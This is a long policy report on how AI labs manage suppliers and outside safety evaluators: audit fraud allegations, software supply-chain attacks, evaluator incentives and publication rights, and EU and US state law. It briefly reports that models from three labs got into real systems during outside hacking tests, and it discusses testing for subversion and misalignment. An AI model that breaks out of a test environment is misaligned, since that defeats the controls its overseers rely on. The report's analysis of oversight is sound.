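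LiteLLM's reported connection to Delve is probably real. According to Digital Today, LiteLLM publicly ended its relationship with Delve after the attack and hired another company, Vanta, to help it recertify. Mercor was not a Delve customer, according to ComplianceHub (2026). One of the lawsuits alleges that LiteLLM used its certificates to reassure downstream users such as Mercor, but even if true, this would not show that anyone at Mercor had read them.

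*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the start-up fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers are former customers who worked from a leaked spreadsheet and found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were almost identical, including their grammatical mistakes. They also accuse the auditor of putting conclusions into draft reports before clients had supplied any evidence.

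Delve denies faking evidence and says that independent, licensed firms issue the reports. It offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which a security specialist tries to break into the customer's systems. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

Templates could explain a lot of shared wording, including shared mistakes, because many honest reports use standard language for common controls, but not a conclusion about a particular company written before anyone had examined it. Delve's point about independent firms doesn't settle whether the audits were done, since an independent firm can sign a report without doing the work. The best evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which should show who tested what, and when.

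The AICPA is looking into allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It has promised to act against any members who broke professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. No regulator or court appears to have made a finding against Delve as of early December 2026.

No one has shown that an honest audit would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, either. A good auditor might have objected to the long-lived credentials. But suppose LiteLLM had listed "we scan every release for security flaws" as a control. The auditor could have sampled 25 releases, found a scan for each and reported no exceptions, and the attackers would still have got in through the scanner.

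### How to test the issuer

A customer who reads a Type 2 report from a reliable issuer learns which controls a qualified outsider tested, over what period, and what the tests found. If the issuer is unreliable, the customer has only the supplier's own claims in a more official format. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be legally liable for it.

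The lab can start by checking the accountant's licence. In the United States, state boards license accounting firms, and AICPA membership is not a substitute for a licence. NASBA's *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* describes CPAverify, a public look-up service that the tax and securities regulators also use. A search takes a few minutes and would expose an unlicensed firm, but a licensed firm can still do poor work.

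Peer review provides some evidence about the auditor's work. The AICPA requires another accounting firm to examine a sample of the auditor's engagements once every three years, and the result is pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. SOC 2 Auditors' *How Does AICPA Peer Review Affect SOC 2 Audit Firm Quality?* criticises most buyers for checking only whether the auditor has enrolled in the programme. Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that enrolled in January 2026 could therefore issue reports until July 2027 before a reviewer looked at any of them.

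A completed peer review may still miss mass-produced SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) tells reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If there are warning signs, such as unreasonable timelines, they may need to compare several files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

A lab can make a similar comparison itself because it probably has reports on several suppliers. If the allegation about the 494 reports is true, any one of them might have looked convincing on its own. But two picked at random would both have come from the near-identical 493 more than 99 per cent of the time (492/494), so a lab that put them side by side would have had a good chance of noticing. It should compare the sections that ought to differ, such as the system description and the exceptions, and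 ignore the standard legal wording.

The lab should also check the dates. If a supplier had no security programme in March but a six-month Type 2 report in April, the lab should ask what the auditor tested.

Finally, the lab can ask the audit firm directly whether the firm issued this report, to this company, with this opinion. It should take the firm's contact details from the licensing board, since a forged report could list false ones. Direct confirmation is a good way to catch forged or altered reports, but it doesn't detect careless auditing, because a careless auditor will confirm a worthless report as its own. To judge the quality of the audit, the lab would have to ask who did the testing and what evidence they examined, and it might need the supplier's permission to get an answer.

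The other kind of certificate in LiteLLM's case, ISO 27001, comes from a certification body rather than an accountant, so the lab would need to check that body's accreditation.

Malicious software can also carry a valid certificate. In May 2026, attackers took over the automatic release process of TanStack, a set of free web-development tools, and published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. VentureBeat reports that each had a genuine certificate of origin, because the packages came from TanStack's real release process. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, ready-to-run copies of its software, so users can check where they came from. A similar check on its PyPI versions could have caught the March attack, which bypassed the official release process, but it would not have caught the TanStack packages.

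### When a supplier changes hands

A supplier can also become riskier even if none of its controls fail. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers of training data, for about $14.3 billion, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other customers included Meta's direct competitors. Scale promised to stay independent and protect its customers' data. Within days, Google, one of its biggest customers, had reportedly made plans to leave. OpenAI ended work that it was already winding down.

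This reaction was sensible even without evidence that Scale had leaked anything, because one of its customers now owned nearly half the company and employed Scale's former chief executive, who knew its business well. A SOC 2 report on Scale could have been just as favourable after the deal as before, since the same staff would have been operating the same controls.

Leaving a supplier protects only what the lab has not yet sent. The contract should therefore require the supplier to tell the lab about a sale or large investment before the deal closes, and should let the lab leave without penalty and have its files deleted. Knowledge held by the supplier's staff is harder to recover. In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former employee stole documents while Mercor was recruiting him, according to ComplianceHub.

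When one supplier buys another, a lab can end up back with a supplier it had rejected. Mercor bought Deeptune, another AI-training start-up, in 2026. If a lab had left Mercor after the breach and moved its work to Deeptune, the purchase would have made the lab a Mercor customer again.

A supplier's interests may change even if its owners don't. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants more business from Chinese AI developers, who compete with its American customers. In December, the founders of two rival data companies attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. According to Куликова's Russian-language article *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive replied that those clients provide less than 1 per cent of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's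 models. The critics would gain if Mercor lost customers, so a lab should not accept their claims without checking. It can ask Mercor whether the people who write the lab's data also work for a competitor, and whether Mercor may resell any of that data.

### Limiting the damage from any supplier

A lab won't find every weak supplier in advance, so it also needs controls that work whichever one fails.

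The simplest defence is to share less, because attackers can't steal from a supplier what the lab never sent. A lab that wants medical answers labelled can leave out the name of the model, the results of earlier training runs and how it plans to combine this data with the rest. It shouldn't hide everything, though, because labellers who know what the data is for can spot gaps in the guidelines. The lab has to decide whether each detail would help a labeller more than a rival.

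Splitting a project between suppliers limits what one breach can expose, but it also gives attackers more targets. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent.

| | One supplier has everything | Two suppliers have half each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach | 5% | 9.75% |
| Chance that everything leaks | 5% | 0.25% |
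| Average share of the material that leaks | 5% | 5% |

Splitting a training plan between two suppliers is worthwhile if a rival who has half of it can't do much without the rest. Splitting doesn't help with contractors' identity documents, because the harm grows with each person affected. And if both suppliers run the same software library, one bad release could expose both halves at once.

Access should expire quickly. After the attack, LiteLLM began replacing its long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones and separating the steps of its release process so that a compromised scanner can't read the publishing credentials. A lab can apply both ideas to suppliers, for example by giving an evaluator a key that works only during the scheduled test, and a data company access to one project's folder only until the project ends. A thief who buys a key after it expires can't use it,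 although malicious code running while the key is valid still can.

The lab can also require suppliers to wait before installing new versions of outside software, as Dholakia and Jaff plan to do. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes, and a security company detected the TanStack attack within 20 minutes. A one-day wait would probably have protected a supplier from both. The supplier needs an exception for urgent security fixes, and the delay works only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime.

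Labs need to follow the same rule. The TanStack attack compromised two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but those two devices did not have them yet.

Deadlines for reporting incidents need to account for the whole chain. Suppose the scanner's developers, the library's developers and the data supplier each have 72 hours to tell the next company after learning of a breach. If they all use the full time, the lab hears about it nine days after the scanner's developers did. The lab can shorten this by requiring the supplier to report a suspected breach, including one at a sub-supplier, within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what the attackers took. The lab can't impose a deadline on the developers of a free library, so someone also has to watch public security warnings.

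That person needs a list of each supplier's sub-suppliers and important software, with version numbers. A lab that had such a list on March 24 could have searched it for "LiteLLM" as soon as the warning appeared and phoned the suppliers that used it the same day. VentureBeat recommends auditing this software every quarter. An out-of-date list could be worse than none if the lab searches it, finds nothing, and concludes that it is safe.

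Last, the lab should practise pausing work with a supplier. On an ordinary weekday, it could tell one supplier that it is running a drill, then time how long it takes to cancel every access key, halt deliveries and set aside the batches that arrived since the supposed breach. The drill may reveal a forgotten account or a training run that can't continue without the next day's delivery. The lab should also agree in advance who pays the contractors during a real pause. Otherwise the contractors, who have the least say in the decision, lose their income, and managers have another reason to delay the pause.

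## Who pays the evaluator and who controls the findings

An evaluator can keep a lab's secrets, run its tests carefully and still write a report that leans towards what the lab hopes to hear. It may depend on the lab for its next contract, for access to models or for permission to publish. Each of these gives it a reason to judge the lab gently, which it can do without lying. Private pollution auditors in India faced similar pressures, and economists have measured what happened when those pressures changed.

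### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed the rules there:

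- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The experimenters assigned one at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of sites and repeated the auditor's readings, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

The old system continued at the other plants, where auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the true figure was 59 per cent. If every plant they reported as over the limit really was, then 93 plants in every 100 got a clean report, and only 41 of those complied. For a regulator who knew nothing else about a plant, a clean report raised the chance that it complied from 41 per cent to only 44 per cent (41/93), so the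 report was almost worthless.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

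Back-checks can deter an auditor even if they cover few readings. Suppose technicians repeat one reading in five. An auditor who invents one reading has an 80 per cent chance of going undetected, but one who invents ten has only an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10).

Because Duflo and colleagues changed several rules together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A lab that pays its evaluators through a pool but never repeats their tests might get most of the benefit or hardly any. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than a model's honesty, because a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. No one has found false reporting on this scale among AI evaluators, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of incentives' effect than of its size.

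### How an honest evaluator becomes lenient

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but whether an assessor gets another contract can still depend on them.

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 on each evaluation and expects five more from the same lab. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points, its expected cost is

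0.20 × 5 × $200,000 = $200,000

which is the whole profit on the current job. Nobody at the lab needs to make a threat. An evaluator that takes no money can face the same problem with access, since it can't study an unreleased model without the lab's permission.

Pressure like this would mostly affect judgement calls, such as whether to spend another week trying to bring out an ability or whether an ambiguous transcript counts as cheating. These choices can matter a great deal, as METR's halved estimate for GPT-5.4 showed.

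A lab that controls which findings are published can also get a misleading result from fair evaluators. Suppose five teams independently measure how often a model completes a hacking task. The true rate is 60 per cent, and the teams' results are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the lab publishes only the lowest result, the published figure will average about 54 per cent. A lab can remove the suspicion that it selected results this way by publishing a list of every evaluation it commissioned, including those whose results it keeps secret.

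### The peanut plant with a "superior" rating

In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in products from the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. Kellogg, a PCA customer, had relied on audits of PCA's plant in Blakely, Georgia, by AIB International, a private inspection company. PCA paid for the audits and knew in advance when the auditor would arrive. In March 2008, AIB rated the plant "superior".

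The New York Times later reported that the auditor had less than a day for the visit and was an expert in fresh produce. He didn't know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella, and the job did not require him to test for it. PCA's own tests had repeatedly found salmonella in its products.

For comparison, Nestlé sent its own inspectors to Blakely in 2002 and to a PCA plant in Texas in 2006, and both times it decided not to buy, according to records that a House of Representatives subcommittee released in 2009. The inspections took place in different years, and one was at a different plant, so payment may not explain the whole difference. But Nestlé's inspectors worked for the company that would suffer if the peanuts were bad.

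PCA's managers also committed fraud, including shipping products with false laboratory certificates, and a jury convicted several of them in 2014. The audit failed without the auditor taking part in the fraud, because it never covered the hazard that mattered.

Kellogg told Congress that it would start auditing suppliers of high-risk ingredients itself. In 2011, a new food-safety law required food companies to analyse and control their hazards. It also created a programme of accredited auditors for foreign plants, who must arrive unannounced and immediately notify the Food and Drug Administration of any serious risk to public health. A lab could similarly write an exception into an evaluator's confidentiality agreement that lets the evaluator warn a regulator or a potential victim without asking permission.

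### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees, partly because it has too few specialists. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

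The FAA had relied on Boeing's safety analysis, which assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken activation of MCAS and respond within about four seconds. Auditors would call the pilots' response a complementary control. But the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the pilots didn't know they might need to respond this way.

In its 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes, the House Transportation Committee describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this result and did not pass it on to the agency. Boeing also made MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, much more powerful during development, and an international panel of regulators found that the FAA had received information about the system only in fragments.

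The committee also cites a 2016 survey of Boeing's FAA representatives. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. There was more to the case than pressure, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.)

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each representative individually and barred companies from interfering with the representatives' work. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on a critical design feature.

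An outside AI evaluator is more independent than Boeing's representatives were, because the lab doesn't employ the evaluator's staff. Boeing's representatives were more like a lab's own safety team, whose tests outsiders often have to accept. If a reviewer's conclusion rests on an internal test, the reviewer should ask to speak privately with the people who ran it.

### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

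OpenAI has published more of its terms than most labs, and those terms have changed considerably in a year. The contract excerpts it released in November 2025 require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work on those models, and the terms of the contract itself. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published findings under OpenAI's review, but readers had little way of knowing what a reviewer had removed.

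In September 2026, OpenAI listed four areas for safety assessors to test and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one area is the company's safety cases, including whether its teams followed the conditions in them. Another is whether its safeguards hold up against attacks. Under the principles, labs get time to fix problems before publication and may request redactions.

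The agreements of November 2026 go further. Transluce has editorial control over its report. It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power it uses. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

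According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on its work. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule on conversations is stricter. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must either get a formal statement from OpenAI, called an attestation, or establish the fact independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

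METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly supply findings to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but it is still unusual for an assessor's client to be its possible future buyer.

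Critics compare these arrangements with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It presents the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord.

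OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access may leave some questions unanswered. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding. If that happens, OpenAI could not use Apollo's report as evidence that its models are safe, even if Apollo found nothing wrong. A headline such as "outside assessors find no subversion" would leave out that the result was inconclusive.

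### Reasons for secrecy, and replies to them

Labs keep some findings confidential because competitors or attackers could use them, particularly before the lab has fixed a flaw. The evidence may also contain customers' data. OpenAI says it also reviews drafts for factual accuracy, which could help an evaluator who has misunderstood an internal system.

The AI Evaluator Forum accepts most of these reasons but wants to limit how labs use them. Under its minimum conditions, a lab may ask for redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. Evaluators may also speak to the lab's board without anyone filtering what they say. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is looser, since "other non-public information" could cover almost anything that happens inside the company. Transluce's chief executive signed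 the Forum's letter, then accepted a pilot that falls short of it, and has openly acknowledged the gap.

Redactions can do harm even if the evaluator keeps full control of the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a lab's monitoring is weak and gives three examples, and the lab removes all three as confidential. The lab can then dismiss the conclusion as unsupported. The evaluator should at least publish how many passages the lab removed, why it removed each one, and whether seeing the passages would make a reader more or less worried.

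Someone other than the lab's managers should also read the full version of the evaluator's report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee lets the committee compare the full and public versions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's executives, but it is part of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

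### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on what employees dare to tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust", said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out.

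Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was making up its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

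OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. A lab is entitled to punish an employee who leaks secrets, and a disclosure to an evaluator can be improper even if the evaluator means well. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the case as a warning about self-regulation, but that argument relies on the researchers' version of events.

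The damage to future evaluations depends less on who was right than on what employees believe. If they think they could lose their jobs for answering METR honestly, they will say less, and METR may never find out what it missed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November agreements partly do this through approved lists and attestations, but they make the rules clearer by narrowing what employees can say. A lab could also promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's question truthfully within the agreed scope.

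### The evaluators' own ties

Evaluators also have personal connections to the labs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from the leading labs. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

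People also move from evaluators to labs. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at UK AISI. An evaluator's staff may therefore be assessing former colleagues or a future employer. Some critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. These links might push an evaluator towards harsher findings, and hopes of a job at the lab might push it towards milder ones, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

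AI companies and safety officials answer that the field is small and that people from the labs are well qualified to judge models. Both points are true, but they are reasons to manage conflicts of interest rather than ignore them. OpenAI says the November protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. For a particular assessment, an evaluator could also keep anyone with a close tie to the lab out of the final judgement and publish the ties of everyone who took part.

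### What the remedies cost

No single arrangement removes every pressure, and each has a price.

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Cost | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing a customer's money | Regular contributions from labs, and staff to run the fund | Large contributors can threaten to leave |
| Assignment by a third party | Labs' freedom to pick a lenient evaluator | Poorer matches of skill to task, and more security checks | The lab still controls access |
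| Rotation | Attachment to a long-standing client | Time for each new team to learn the lab's systems | Every team may still want to be invited back |
| Publication rights | Quiet suppression of bad findings | Legal review, and perhaps less access | A lab can withhold the evidence in the first place |
| Government testing | Dependence on the lab's money | Taxes, specialist salaries and secure facilities | Political pressure, and access that may be voluntary |

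Pooled funding works only if the labs can't direct the pool. If three labs provide most of the money and can withdraw it at a month's notice, an evaluator still has to worry about offending them. Multi-year commitments from the labs would help. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be confident that their funding will survive unflattering findings, and to have protection against retaliatory lawsuits. Donations can replace lab money, as at METR, but an evaluator then depends on its donors, who may also have strong views about AI.

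Assigning evaluators at random is harder for AI than it was for pollution. Many auditors can measure smoke from a chimney, but perhaps only three or four organisations can examine a model's internal activity, and one of them may have a conflict of interest. An independent body could instead draw at random from a short list of qualified evaluators, or let the lab veto one name for a stated reason.

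US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step down after five years. For short AI assessments, it would usually be better to rotate the person who leads the assessment and keep the same organisation, because a new organisation would have less time for testing. In a six-week pilot, a new team that needs three weeks to learn the lab's tools has three weeks left for testing, while a returning team that needs only one week has five.

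A lab will show less to an evaluator who can publish everything. A reasonable compromise is to give the evaluator an unconditional right to publish its conclusions, the terms of its access and any disagreement with the lab, while letting the lab ask for redactions of the evidence.

Government testers don't need a lab's business, but they may need its cooperation. Anthropic, for example, was able to decline UK AISI's request to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A government that requires testing without hiring enough specialists may end up delegating the work to the labs, as the FAA did to Boeing. A government can also set the wrong scope for the tests it requires. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on auditing AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour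 much.

A lab that wants credible findings can act before anyone sets up a pool or passes a law. For example, it could pay in advance for six evaluations over two years, with no right to cancel because of the results. In the earlier calculation, an evaluator that wrote a harsh report in the first year would then lose no income until the contract came up for renewal. The lab could also pay a second team to repeat a random tenth of the tests, as Gujarat's technicians did, and let both teams publish the comparison.

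## What laws, standards and public commitments require

A lab that outsources its hacking tests is in a similar position to a bank that outsources its payments. Bank regulators have spelled out what the bank must still do. The rules for AI developers are newer, and few of them address suppliers directly.

### What banks must still do themselves

In June 2023, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued joint guidance on banks' use of outside companies. Under it, a bank has the same duty to operate safely and obey the law whether its own staff or an outside company does the work. The guidance isn't legally binding, but examiners look at how banks manage their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding. Since January 2025, it has held banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy computing services fully responsible for their legal duties,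 whatever they outsource.

| | US guidance | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Before signing, look into the supplier's finances, experience, security and key staff | Before signing, assess the supplier's suitability, the risks and any conflicts of interest |
| Audit rights | Consider negotiating a right to audit and to require fixes | For critical functions, the contract must give the firm and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit |
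| Subcontracting | Settle whether the supplier may subcontract and when it must notify the bank | The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract, and the firm must consider whether a long chain would stop it from monitoring the work |
| Concentration | Consider whether several activities depend on one provider | Consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and how much already depends on it |
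| Exit | Plan how to move the work elsewhere, bring it in-house or stop it | For critical functions, keep a tested exit plan and put a transition period in the contract |

Sometimes a bank can't get the information it wants about a supplier, perhaps because the supplier is new or refuses a site visit. US regulators expect the bank to record what it couldn't find out, assess the risk this creates and look for another way to reduce it. If an evaluator won't share its network settings, a lab could similarly record the refusal, then run the hacking tests in its own environment or use a different evaluator.

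For critical functions, a 2024 regulation made under DORA bars financial firms from relying over time on certificates and audit reports, such as SOC reports, alone. A firm can use a report only if, among other things, the scope includes the key controls the firm depends on, the firm is satisfied that the auditor is competent, and the auditor tested whether the controls worked in practice. The firm must also have a contractual right to ask for a wider scope and to carry out its own audits. If an evaluator's SOC report left out its test machines, a lab with these rights could ask for next year's report to include them, or audit the machines itself.

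European regulators also supervise some suppliers directly, because one failure could affect many firms. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the biggest cloud companies. AI evaluation is similarly concentrated on a smaller scale, since models from three labs got into real systems during tests by a single company, Irregular. The AI rules described below do not assign anyone to supervise an evaluator that several labs share.

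A lab that sells its models to European banks will encounter the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) as a supplier, although the act doesn't regulate AI labs as financial firms. A bank may ask the lab for audit rights, a list of subcontractors and an exit plan. The lab could then ask its own evaluators and data companies for much the same things.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

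The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as helping people make biological weapons. A developer can use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that it complies. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. Meta announced that month that it would not sign.

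Signatories commit to having independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. These evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, have appropriate information security, and agree to protect confidential material.

One of the two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators applies when a lab's new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. The lab makes that comparison itself. If the earlier assessment missed a dangerous ability, the exemption could let the same ability go undetected in the new model.

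The other exception applies if the lab looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't appoint any. The lab must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable, given how few organisations can do the most specialised tests, but a lab could make it easier to qualify for the exception by offering evaluators too little access or money. To judge whether the search was serious, a regulator would need to see what the lab offered and who turned it down.

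The Code also forbids a lab to store or analyse an evaluator's inputs to the model, or the model's answers, without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise the lab could learn the test questions and train the next model on them. But a lab that wants to monitor a hacking test live has to read this material, so the lab and the evaluator should agree in advance that the lab's security staff may watch the run and that nobody who trains models may see the transcripts.

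### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires labs to disclose outside evaluation but doesn't require them to use it. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including its approach to using third parties. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. A lab that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that.

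California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab could be liable for exaggerating the results of an outside test. This gives labs another reason to read the test transcripts before quoting a score. The Governor of California (2025) announced that the Attorney General's office could seek civil penalties for violations and that the law would protect whistleblowers who disclose significant risks.

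In 2026, California passed two laws about auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the first, which the governor signed on September 9. The law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. A designated organisation could charge market rates but could not accept payment that depends on its findings. The California State Senate calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organisations. An audit that follows the identified standards would count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm but wouldn't settle the case.

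The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to a digest of the bill on CalMatters, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry. In a committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, California State Assembly staff noted that the state had enacted no requirement for independent AI audits, a gap they saw as increasingly significant. The version that passed doesn't create such a requirement.

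### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the only one of the three to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall outside it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

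The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version lawmakers considered before the governor signed it, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of these models. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the same terms on access to documents in the enacted law.

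The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor confirms whether a company complies with its own standards. If a lab's framework states only that it "uses qualified outside evaluators where appropriate", the auditor can check that the lab hired some. If another lab promises to obtain a dated record showing that an attempt to connect to the internet failed before every outside hacking test, its auditor can ask for those records and report any that are missing.

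The second lab has made a much more useful promise but is also more likely to fail an audit, which gives labs a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The law partly counteracts this by requiring the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including who is responsible for making sure that employees and contractors follow the framework. An auditor could use that requirement to examine how the lab supervises its evaluators, though a cautious one might check only who is formally responsible.

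The law only partly covers outside testing before release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, but giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. This exemption makes sense because evaluators need to see a model before the public does. It also means a lab can send its most capable unreleased model to an evaluator without first publishing a report on it. The lab's general framework must still describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, but it doesn't have to cover the evaluator's test network.

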